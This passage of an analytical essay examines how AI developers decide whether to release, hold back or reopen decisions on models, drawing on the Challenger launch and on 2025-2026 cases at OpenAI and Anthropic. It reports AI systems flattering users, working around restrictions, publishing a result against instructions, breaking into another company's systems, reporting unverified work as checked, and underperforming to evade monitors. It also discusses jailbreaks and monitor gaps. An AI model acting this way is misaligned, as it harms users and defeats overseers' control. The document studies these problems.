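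Business researchers ran into this problem when companies began to describe their investments as options. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that a company gains flexibility from being able to abandon a project, not from splitting one large payment into several small ones. They note that option methods give good guidance on whether to start a project but much less on what to do after the first go. A team can always say that a failing product needs another market or one more technical improvement, and nobody can prove otherwise. An AI company's launch team can similarly ask for one more filter.

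*Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws on earlier work to list what a real option needs: a credible right, a limited downside and a meaningful later decision. A company that has published a model's weights has no credible right to withdraw the model. A model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week does not have a limited downside. If executives would keep selling a model whatever they learned about it, there is no meaningful later decision.

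Adner and Levinthal propose specifying a project's aims, success criteria and deadline quite rigidly at the start. A company that sticks to them may abandon a project that has failed at its original purpose but led to something valuable. For a safety gate, the equivalent is to decide before release which results would lead to withdrawal, and to rehearse the withdrawal while few people depend on the model. Over several models, the company could also get a rough estimate of q by comparing how often results met its criterion for withdrawal with how often it withdrew a model.

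## The case for holding to a decision

The right to reopen a decision is useful only if the second decision is likely to be at least as good as the first. There are reasons to expect it to be worse, especially when the first decision was no-go.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that it fails all five independent attempts is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so it has about a 41% chance of passing at least once, even if nobody cheats.

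The usual correction is to raise the pass mark so that each attempt is harder to pass. If the model has a 2% chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least one of five attempts is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, which is what the company accepted for a single attempt. A misuse filter that really blocks 98.46% of dangerous requests has about a 10% chance of blocking at least 990 in a sample of 1,000. If the company plans five attempts, it should require 993, which this filter would reach only about 1.4% of the time. The higher mark also fails more good filters. One that really blocks 99.5% would fall short of 990 about 1% of the time, but short of 993 about 13%.

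A company that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can allow a 5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, 2.5% on the second, and half the previous chance on each later attempt. The total never exceeds 10%.

This works only if the company records every attempt. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the test passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones.

| Complete record | Chance that the model is unsafe |
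|---|---|
| Passed at the first attempt | 3% |
| Failed once, then passed | 32% |
| Failed twice, then passed | 90% |

An executive who saw only the final pass would put the chance at 3% in all three cases.

Someone who favours reopening can accept all of this, because the arithmetic is an objection only to unrecorded retries. A second review can still take the first result into account. The arithmetic also assumes that the model and its safeguards stay the same. If engineers rebuild the filter after each failure, the earlier failures are weaker evidence about the latest version. But those failures should still count after a small adjustment, or the team could discard them by changing one rule.

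### Pressure to proceed

A no-go decision costs the company money every day it stands, through idle chips and postponed sales. A go decision has no comparable daily cost, and its risk, much of which falls on other people, is invisible until something goes wrong. A company that reviews both kinds of decision equally often will therefore tend to move towards go decisions over time.

Suppose commercial pressure alone gives a no-go decision a 10% chance of being reversed at each monthly review, while a go decision has only a 2% chance. After a year, 28% of no-go decisions would never have been reversed, compared with 78% of go decisions, regardless of the models' merits.

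### The night before the Challenger launch

The best-documented example of a no-go being reversed under pressure comes from the space shuttle program. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, and a leak could destroy the shuttle. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the boosters.

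The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the launch decision from testimony. NASA's formal gate, the Flight Readiness Review, ended in a go decision on 15 January 1986, subject to some remaining work. On 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C), and managers asked everyone to call if they saw a problem.

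On a conference call that began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's engineers in Utah told NASA staff that cold would harden the O-rings and slow them as they moved to seal the joints. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had got past the primary seals than on any other flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below that temperature. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

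NASA's managers objected. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. When asked to put numbers on his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but he wouldn't launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the shuttle might then have to wait until April.

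Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private, but the break lasted about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against the launch, using a sketch and photographs, until they saw that they were persuading no one. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m., Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

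Nobody measured anything new during the break. Mason recalled someone pointing out, more clearly than before, that O-rings had still sealed in earlier tests after engineers cut away up to 0.125 inches of them. But according to Mulloy, the full-scale tests of damaged O-rings were all done at ambient temperature, so they couldn't show how cold would affect the seal.

But the burden of proof had changed. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening he was trying to prove that the motor would fail, and he couldn't. He didn't notice the change until several days later.

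Witnesses disagreed about how much NASA influenced the reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had found the recommendation unacceptable and asked for a reassessment. Mulloy denied that NASA had directed one. NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together" (Los Angeles Times, *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, 1986). Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commissioners nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

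The case for the no-go was stronger than anyone on the call showed. The managers had compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had happened in both warm and cold weather. When the Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. Thiokol had also bench-tested O-rings in early 1985. At 100°F they stayed in contact with the moving metal, at 75°F they lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F they still hadn't regained it after ten minutes. An honest review of the complete record could have confirmed the no-go without new tests.

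Holding to the original decision would not have saved Challenger, though. That decision was the go given at the readiness review on 15 January, and the engineers were trying to reopen it because of a new weather forecast. If NASA had refused to reconsider it, the agency would have launched without discussing their concerns. The pressure to proceed is therefore a reason to make a no-go harder to reopen, but not to make every decision final.

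### How O-ring damage became acceptable

By January 1986, NASA had been approving flights for years despite O-ring damage on earlier ones. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, according to the Presidential Commission, they raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches of erosion and had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing.

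In June 1985, engineers found that a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Mulloy and a Marshall committee responded with a *launch constraint*, which required them to address the problem before each flight. Mulloy then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. The officials above Marshall who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The commissioners thought that the waivers had come at the expense of safety and that managers had put the schedule first.

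The sociologist Diane Vaughan started from much the same view. She chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct, but after years in NASA's records she concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct", as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). A waiver at NASA was a signed document that allowed an exception to a rule after an extra review, rather than a way to ignore the rule. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked one of the commissioners, appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle parts too, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

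She found that engineers and managers repeatedly treated new damage as a sign of danger, analysed it, and then redefined it as an acceptable risk. A successful flight then became a precedent for the next decision. Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had helped write these analyses. The warnings were also easy to misread at the time. Several clean flights might follow a fix, or the damage might seem to have an unusual cause, and frequent damage came to seem routine.

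Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. Her 1996 book popularised the concept, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She later compared Challenger with the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 and found the same gradual normalization, this time of foam coming off the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights.

The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ about motives. The commissioners say managers played down their engineers' warnings, whereas Vaughan says engineers and managers agreed until the final evening that the boosters were safe enough to fly. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, goes further in defending the managers, arguing that they had studied the joints carefully, believed them safe and so could not have prevented the accident. But it relies partly on what those managers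 said afterwards, when they had strong reason to defend themselves.

Vaughan's account better explains why so many competent people approved so many flights, but she may overstate how far they agreed. She reads Boisjoly's warning of a catastrophe, in a July 1985 memo, as a standard term for a category of failure. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as a formality. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors until the company fixed the seals, but hadn't told the right people.

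If Vaughan is mostly right, removing the commercial pressure isn't enough. Honest reviewers who compare each result with the previous one can come to accept something they would have rejected at the start. The shuttle reviewers would have done better to keep the original criterion, that hot gas should not reach the seals, and to treat any change to it as a separate decision with its own justification.

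### Approving what can be undone

People may also approve something more easily if they think they can undo it. An executive who expects to be able to withdraw a bad model next month may read the test results less carefully.

Leniency at the gate could cancel much of the benefit of reopening decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 60 unsafe ones passed. Suppose the prospect of withdrawal makes reviewers so lenient that 120 unsafe ones pass, and the company later withdraws half of them. It still has 60 unsafe models in use, and the other 60 have had time to do harm.

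The experimental evidence that reviewers are less careful when a decision can be reopened is weak. The participants in Rauchs and Willinger's experiment took irreversibility into account, but any sensible decision-maker would do that. To show carelessness, an experimenter would need to give two groups of reviewers the same safety file with planted errors, tell only one group that its decision was final, and count how many errors each group found.

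A right to withdraw a model could encourage complacency, particularly if nobody has tested whether the withdrawal would work. The space shuttle provides a suggestive case, though not an experiment. In early 1985, Thiokol justified damage to the primary O-ring partly by assuming that the backup would seal, even though NASA had classified the joint since December 1982 as having no reliable backup. NASA's top-level review in February 1985 still accepted the damage, partly because of "redundancy". Thiokol's managers relied on the backup again on the night before the Challenger launch.

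The best reply also comes from the shuttle, whose managers were not careful enough even though nobody can call back a rocket after liftoff. Making decisions final is therefore an unreliable way to make people take them seriously. A more direct way would be to require gatekeepers to state how much they are relying on a later withdrawal, and to let them count on it only if the company has rehearsed it.

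### Decisions that others rely on

Other people have to plan around a gate decision. A hospital group won't rebuild its appointment system around a model that might disappear next week. Safety staff who win a no-go and see executives overturn it a month later may not bother to argue for the next one. A regulator who has accepted a company's plan to withhold a model needs to know that the company will keep to the plan after the regulator moves on to other work.

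Holding to a decision is especially important between rivals, because one company may hold back only if it expects another to do the same. Suppose a company gains 3 if it and its rival both withhold a dangerous model, loses 5 if it withholds its own alone, and gains nothing by releasing. It should hold back only if it is more than 62.5% sure that its rival will. If the rival reviews its no-go every month, with a 10% chance of reversing it each time, the no-go has only a 53% chance of lasting six months. If the monthly chance of reversal were 2%, the no-go would have an 89% chance of lasting that long.

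One reply is that people can rely on a rule for changing a decision as well as on the decision itself. The hospital group needs to know what would make the developer withdraw the model, how much notice it would get and whether it could go back to an older version. It doesn't need a promise that the developer will never withdraw the model. A rival could similarly rely on a published statement of what evidence would reverse a no-go decision. Such rules work less well in an emergency, when the developer may have to cut off access without notice.

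Predictability can also be a reason to go ahead. When Mulloy objected to a new criterion on the eve of a launch, he was defending a settled procedure against a late change, which would have been reasonable in most circumstances. But a company that keeps a model in use for consistency can't compensate everyone the model harms, whereas it can compensate customers who relied on a model it withdraws. The need for commitment therefore supports a firm no-go more strongly than a firm go.

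### An asymmetric rule

These arguments suggest a rule in which credible doubt is enough to reopen a go decision, but only new evidence can reopen a no-go decision. Someone other than the original decision-maker has to hear that evidence.

Credible doubt means a specific, checkable reason to think that the model may not meet the criterion. It doesn't have to be proof. New evidence can include a new analysis of old data, but it has to relate to the reason for the no-go. Commercial urgency, a repeat of the same argument and an uncounted retest don't qualify.

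On 27 January 1986, the forecast and the engineers' concern about the seals would have been enough to reopen the decision to launch. Once Thiokol had recommended against launching, the tests of cut O-rings would probably not have been enough to reopen that recommendation, because they didn't address the cold. If the tests had been enough, someone outside the teleconference would have considered whether to change the recommendation. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, but Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. Aldrich and two other senior officials involved in the launch decision never heard about Thiokol's objection. One of them, the launch director Gene Thomas, told the Presidential Commission that he would not have launched if he had had the temperature information.

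The delay might have been short. Mulloy spoke of a delay until April, but in the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had favoured waiting only until noon or later the next day.

But one disaster can't establish the rule. People study Challenger because it ended badly, and NASA had waived the constraint on six consecutive earlier flights without losing a shuttle. A new decision-maker might not have helped much if he had seen only a summary. Vaughan describes how the readiness reviews cut thick packages of engineering charts to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top, and removed the ambiguities. Whoever hears a reopened case needs the original evidence and direct access to the people who disagree.

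### What the asymmetric rule costs

The rule will sometimes stop a safe model, and it makes that mistake harder to correct. In the example of 1,000 models, the test passes 760 safe and 60 unsafe models, and stops 40 safe and 140 unsafe ones. Suppose that, under the asymmetric rule:

- credible doubts arise about 76 of the safe models that passed and 30 of the unsafe ones, and a second hearing stops 19 of the safe models and 18 of the unsafe ones;
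- new evidence turns up in favour of 20 of the safe models that failed and 10 of the unsafe ones, and the new decision-maker approves 16 of the safe models and 2 of the unsafe ones.

As before, each safe model in use is worth 1 and each unsafe one is worth −9. If the company pauses a safe model for a hearing and then restores it, the model loses a tenth of its value.

| Policy | Safe models in use | Unsafe models in use | Net value |
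|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to every decision | 760 | 60 | +220 |
| Give every rejected model one more test | 798 | 102 | −120 |
| Asymmetric rule | 757 | 44 | +355 |

The asymmetric rule leaves 43 safe models out of use, only three more than holding to every decision. Retesting every rejected model would leave out just two safe models but let through 42 more unsafe ones.

The ranking depends on the stakes. If an unsafe model lost only half as much as a safe one gained, the extra test would be the best of the three policies. The extra test and the asymmetric rule break even at a loss of about 0.8. A company deciding whether a chatbot may use a more casual tone doesn't need special protection for its no-go decisions.

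The ranking also depends on limiting hearings to credible doubts. If a hunch were enough to force a hearing, and all 820 approved models had one, equally accurate hearings would stop 190 safe models and 36 unsafe ones, and the company would pause the other 570 safe models unnecessarily. This would still be better than holding to every decision with a loss of 9, but considerably worse with a loss of 3. A launch team's rivals inside the company could also raise doubts to delay a model they disliked, so someone has to be able to dismiss weak objections quickly and record why.

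These figures are invented, and the real harm from a false stop is hard to see. An unsafe release can lead to an investigation, but nobody investigates a vaccine that arrived a year late because a company withheld a safe model. The company may therefore underestimate how much its caution harms other people, just as it may underestimate the harm from a release. Whenever it issues a no-go, it could reduce its underestimate of the harm from caution by estimating the benefits forgone and setting a date to look for new evidence. If it can withdraw a model quickly and fully, option value also favours a limited release over a long stop.

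A rule that makes a no-go hard to reverse may also discourage executives from issuing one. An executive who knows a no-go could last for months may approve a doubtful model and trust that someone will catch the problem and object later. A hold with a stated condition, such as 300 more clean runs, gives that executive an easier way to refuse. If the model meets the condition, the company can proceed without reversing a decision.

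## Release and internal-use decisions of 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have held back several models, and several of their go decisions have been reopened. None of the cases below involved published weights, so the developer could always cut off access.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users. It also fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which is worrying in a product people turn to when distressed.

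A week later, OpenAI published an account of what went wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the good metrics, despite the testers' vague unease, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

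The metrics deserved less weight than they got, because people tend to like flattery. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 5% of updates make a model badly sycophantic, and users like 90% of updates whether or not they do. User approval then gives no evidence about whether an update is sycophantic. If testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the others, they will have doubts about 25 sycophantic updates and 95 others in every 1,000. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has a 21% chance of being sycophantic, up from 5%. Testers' vague doubts can thus be better evidence of sycophancy than a precise measure of what users like.

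OpenAI watched the update over the weekend, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about a day and could not undo the conversations people had already had with the updated model.

OpenAI had no standard for sycophancy, so it had to revise its launch criterion. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and honesty, could block future launches even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned specific tests for sycophancy.

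### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI reopened a decision about internal use when it paused staff access to a long-running model that had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company's existing tests were suited to models that work on shorter tasks.

Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, whereas this one often kept trying to get round it. In one case it published a result, a faster way to train a small language model, on a public website despite instructions to share it only within the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other participants in a public contest had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries credited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The result was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure, just as it could not undo the release of a model's weights.

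During the pause, OpenAI built tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task. A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a series of acceptable steps that add up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access on the basis of this evidence. In July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

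The replay was a sensible but narrow test. OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already failed, so the results show little about new kinds of failure, which were the reason for the pause. The model also may not have attempted the same thing the second time. OpenAI did not state what result the model needed to pass or how long the pause lasted.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. That user is usually an employee who wants the task finished, so the person making the go/no-go decision has a personal reason to approve.

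### The gate before wider internal use of Astra

OpenAI was stricter with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards during development too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the company then required before staff in general could use Astra models as coding agents:

1. Each model goes through alignment evaluations, which test whether it behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying within its permissions. The evaluations are "blocking", so a model that fails them cannot go further.
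2. A period of restricted deployment follows, in which the company can watch the model at work before it widens access.

OpenAI has described the gate's position in slightly different ways. Its *Safety overview* (2026) places the evaluations before internal use, while *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a mandatory gate before "broader internal deployment". The difference matters because even a few engineers with wide permissions could do a lot of damage with a model that hasn't passed the evaluations.

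The alignment tests that OpenAI published before the release illustrate the kind of evidence available. In one, testers set very hard or impossible tasks and made a forbidden shortcut available. They based it on an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block.

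The observed failure rate was zero, but even 200 runs without a failure could not rule out a true rate of 1.5%. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's limitations section to clarify that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. Still, a gate that relies on evaluations is weaker if the model can manipulate them.

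OpenAI therefore continues to monitor the model after the gate. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. In the most serious cases, safety, security and research staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the user alone no longer decides whether it continues. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers.

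OpenAI applied the new safeguards to existing work too, and paused non-compliant Astra jobs until they complied. In effect, it reopened all its earlier permissions at once. But OpenAI doesn't specify a pass mark or who decides when it describes the gate.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

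In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, explains the first requirement as doing only what the user has authorised. The second means reporting what the model did, including anything it couldn't complete. The two faults make each other worse, because a user can often repair the damage if a model oversteps and admits it, but may never find out if its report is misleading.

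Jain also described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely oversteps, but it is lazy. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose one model scores 80 for persistence and 95 for staying within scope, and its successor scores 95 and 90. The successor oversteps in 10% of tasks instead of 5%, but its average score is 92.5 instead of 87.5. The successor would do better at a gate that used the average, so each quality needs its own minimum score.

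Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, just as a carmaker would be right to withhold a car whose brakes sometimes failed. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but said OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms and that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

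Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the problem. A convincing go decision would therefore need good results on tests that OpenAI had not used to correct the model.

OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The successor was a new model with its own gate decision, so OpenAI did not have to reopen the earlier no-go. OpenAI's September statement gave no figure for the standard it applied, so it can't be used to check whether the successor met the same one.

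### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic had held back a model for longer earlier in the year. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei, defending the company's record in October 2026, disclosed that the delay lasted about four months. According to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February, but its safeguards against misuse for hacking were not ready. It gave access only to a few partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences, and released the class to the public in June.

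Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. This was strong evidence of danger. In April, Anthropic announced that it would limit the model to defensive work and named eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. By June, the number of partners had grown to about 200, in more than 15 countries.

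The Decoder compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI released it nine months later, when the harm it feared had not appeared. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the delay had been useful because others could easily replicate the work. Withholding a model achieves more if competitors are months behind and someone uses the time well. Amodei says that Anthropic's partners used the time well, and that the delay helped many companies prepare for AI with strong hacking skills.

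A hold can also delay protection for organisations without access. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a tool "barely moves the needle" for the industry if only 200 organisations have it. When Anthropic released the technology more widely, he expected other defenders to be able to search their own code as fast as their attackers could.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*. He wrote this months later, in reply to a critic who had accused the company of caring mainly about winning. But the restriction had been public since April, so there is public evidence besides his account for at least two of the four months.

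### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The hold ended on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. When the model's filters detect a risky request in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, they send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". In more than 1,000 hours of testing, testers had found no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past safeguards on almost any request).

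This was good evidence for a limited claim. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 hours without a success can't rule out a rate of one success every 333 hours. At that rate, 10,000 users who each spent an hour trying would succeed about 30 times. The result also doesn't rule out a method that works only on certain requests. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days to help detect new attacks, so it evidently expected some.

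Anthropic also disclosed that the model had reported work as verified without running the check, and had sometimes acted recklessly while recognising that the action was problematic. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for similar faults. The two models may have differed greatly in how often they misbehaved, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was stricter.

The US government issued its export control directive on 12 June, three days after the launch, in response to another company's report of a way around the safeguards. The government had not approved the release and was not applying Anthropic's criterion, so the directive was more an outside no-go than a reopening of Anthropic's own decision.

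On the seventh day of the suspension, thezvi reported in *AI #173* that the administration would allow Fable back once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. He considered a fix impossible because a model that is good at writing secure code also understands insecure code, and he thought no filter could separate the two uses finely enough. In his view, Anthropic would have to either stop filtering such requests or remove much of the model's ability to program.

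He is probably right that no filter could separate the uses perfectly. But Anthropic might have been able to block the particular method officials knew about, though this would have meant refusing more legitimate work. So whether Anthropic could have met the condition depends on what officials meant by a fix.

The suspension lasted about 18 days. The government lifted it without explanation, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met the condition or officials dropped it. The next developer whose model is suspended won't know what it has to do to get the suspension lifted.

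### Anthropic's holds of November 2026

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed two further holds. He wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

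The release hold depends on a condition and has no set end date. Johnson treats it as part of a six-week delay, but that delay applies to the start of training for Anthropic's next model.

The hold delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, were still available on 1 December, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Scripps News also reports both the pause and Anthropic's continued updates to Fable and Mythos.

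Amodei's wording best fits a hold on models more capable than those already on sale. He wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models require", and that the hold would last until Anthropic "can improve" them, so the work was apparently unfinished at the end of November. Anthropic may instead have started the hold after 9 November, or ended an earlier one by releasing the 5.2 models.

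A developer can consistently approve a filter for one model and reject it for a stronger one. Suppose the filter lets through 1% of dangerous requests, and each success with the stronger model does five times as much harm. To keep the total harm the same, the filter can let through only 0.2%. Amodei gave no such figure and did not name the delayed models.

The blog techtrenches.dev is sceptical of Anthropic's delays in general, because the 5.2 models arrived ten days before the company's shares began trading on 19 November and because outsiders can't check a delay to a plan they never saw. The point about checking is fair, but the timing doesn't show that the release hold cost Anthropic nothing, since the models it delayed would presumably have earned money too. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic, according to Johnson, and might be able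 to confirm the hold if the company let them publish what they saw.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable models, with an exemption for safety work. Nobody has to approve anything when the wait ends, so it is not a gate, but it gives testers two weeks to find a reason to extend it.

### The decisions compared

The withdrawals of the GPT-4o update and Claude Fable 5 each began three days after release. In both cases, important evidence came from outside the developer, through users' feedback on GPT-4o and another company's report on Fable 5. OpenAI's long-horizon model also had failures that appeared only in use, but the company had limited and monitored that use from the start.

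Thiokol reversed its decision without new evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have done the same after deciding to hold back a model. Anthropic released the Mythos class with improved filters, and OpenAI moved on to a different model. But companies choose which decisions to hold back a model they announce, and a company that reversed one under commercial pressure would have little reason to publicise the reversal.

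| Gate and first decision | Evidence at the time | What people learned later | Who acted, and how fast | What they undid | What a go required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, release: go | Good test results and user ratings, uneasy testers | The model flattered users and encouraged impulsive acts | OpenAI began the rollback after three days | OpenAI restored the old version, but past conversations remained | Tests for sycophancy, and a review that testers' doubts could block |
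| Long-horizon model, limited internal use: go | Tests suited to shorter tasks | The model persistently worked around restrictions | OpenAI, which did not disclose how fast | OpenAI paused access, but others kept using a result the model had published | New tests, monitoring of whole tasks and a replay of past failures |
| Claude Fable 5, release: go | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Another company found a way around the safeguards | The US government, three days after launch | Access stopped for about 18 days | A fix for the jailbreak, though officials never explained why they lifted the restrictions |
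| GPT-6.1 Astra, release: no-go | Shortfalls in staying within scope and reporting its work | No later findings announced | OpenAI, before release | Nothing, as the public never had access | Better results in both respects, with no published pass mark |
| Claude Mythos class, release: hold | Strong hacking skills and unready safeguards | Improved filters withstood extensive testing | Anthropic, which held the class back for about four months | Anthropic ended the hold by releasing Fable 5 | Safeguards robust enough for general release |
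| Newer Anthropic models, release: hold, with limited internal use of one | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | No later findings announced | Anthropic, before release | Nothing on sale, though some launches moved back | Better classifiers for release, and more testing and stronger controls for internal use |

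## Training runs stopped, delayed and restarted

A company deciding whether to start or continue a training run has to rely on evidence from smaller runs, checkpoints and the state of its safeguards. It can't test the finished model, as it could before a release, because that model doesn't exist yet.

### The evidence at a training gate

A company can learn fairly cheaply from a smaller run how a training method affects a model's behaviour. But it wants the large run because it expects a more capable model, and the extra capability could also make that model dangerous. The company therefore learns least from the small run about what it most needs to know, which is how dangerous the extra capability would be.

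Checkpoints come from the run being judged, but their test results are always somewhat out of date. If engineers test a checkpoint every ten days and the tests take four days, the latest result can describe the model as it was up to 14 days earlier, which is almost a quarter of a 60-day run.

The company can test its safeguards before the run starts by having its strongest existing model try to get past them. If that model fails, the safeguards can probably contain it, but they may not contain the stronger model that the run is supposed to produce.

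In November 2026, OpenAI said it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment then. Alignment becomes more important as the model gets wider access. A training gate therefore depends less on whether the model behaves well than on whether staff would notice misbehavior and could stop it before it did any damage.

Much of the guidance on AI safety concerns deployment. Feakins and colleagues define safety cases in terms of deployment, although Buhl and colleagues also allow for safety cases that cover training. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally, so it may not cover a model that is still in training.

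### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its post of 18 August. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

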